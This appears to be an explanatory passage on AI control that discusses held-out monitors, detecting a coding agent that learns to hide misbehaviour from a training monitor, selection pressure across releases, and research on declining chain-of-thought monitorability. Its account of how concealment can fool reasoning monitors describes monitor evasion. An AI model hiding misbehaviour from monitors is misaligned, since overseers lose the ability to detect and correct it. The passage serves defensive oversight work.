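A fallible monitor becomes less useful when a policy trains against it, so a developer can keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking. Suppose that, for the coding agent that produced 10 alarms after training, a second, held-out monitor also detects 40% of open misbehaviour. This monitor will raise about 10 alarms if the agent has mostly stopped misbehaving, but still about 40 if the agent has learned to hide its misbehaviour from the first monitor only. The developer can therefore detect such concealment by comparing the two monitors' alarm counts.

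A held-out monitor helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the monitor used in training. Concealment that fools one monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may fool every monitor that reads it, and both would then raise the same number of alarms. A held-out monitor that uses other evidence, such as the agent's actions or a probe on its activations, is more likely to detect the concealment. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if monitoring its models' reasoning stops working, although the company is investing in a combination of other methods.

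A developer who holds a monitor out of training can't use its alarms to correct the policy directly. Indirect use also gradually makes the monitor less reliable. If the developer trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest alarms, they may select the version that is best at hiding misbehavior from the monitor. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of training against the monitor, because choosing one of ten versions conveys at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information, while a training run can use the monitor's score on every task. The pressure adds up if the developer repeats the choice for every release.

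A monitor can also influence training by accident. If a company trains its next coding agent on records of successful sessions, and a classifier blocked some commands in those sessions, the new agent learns partly from which commands the classifier allowed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a similar accident, in which a model's reasoning reaches the system that grades its work.

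Keeping every monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays informative. The same paper identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of decline, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports concern that changes in training methods or data could have this effect. Anwar and colleagues produced a decline by training a model to reason more briefly. On a set of science questions, a judge model's rating of the completeness and readability of the reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their repair method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Developers therefore have to keep measuring how well a held-out monitor detects known examples of misbehaviour, even if the policy has never trained against that monitor.
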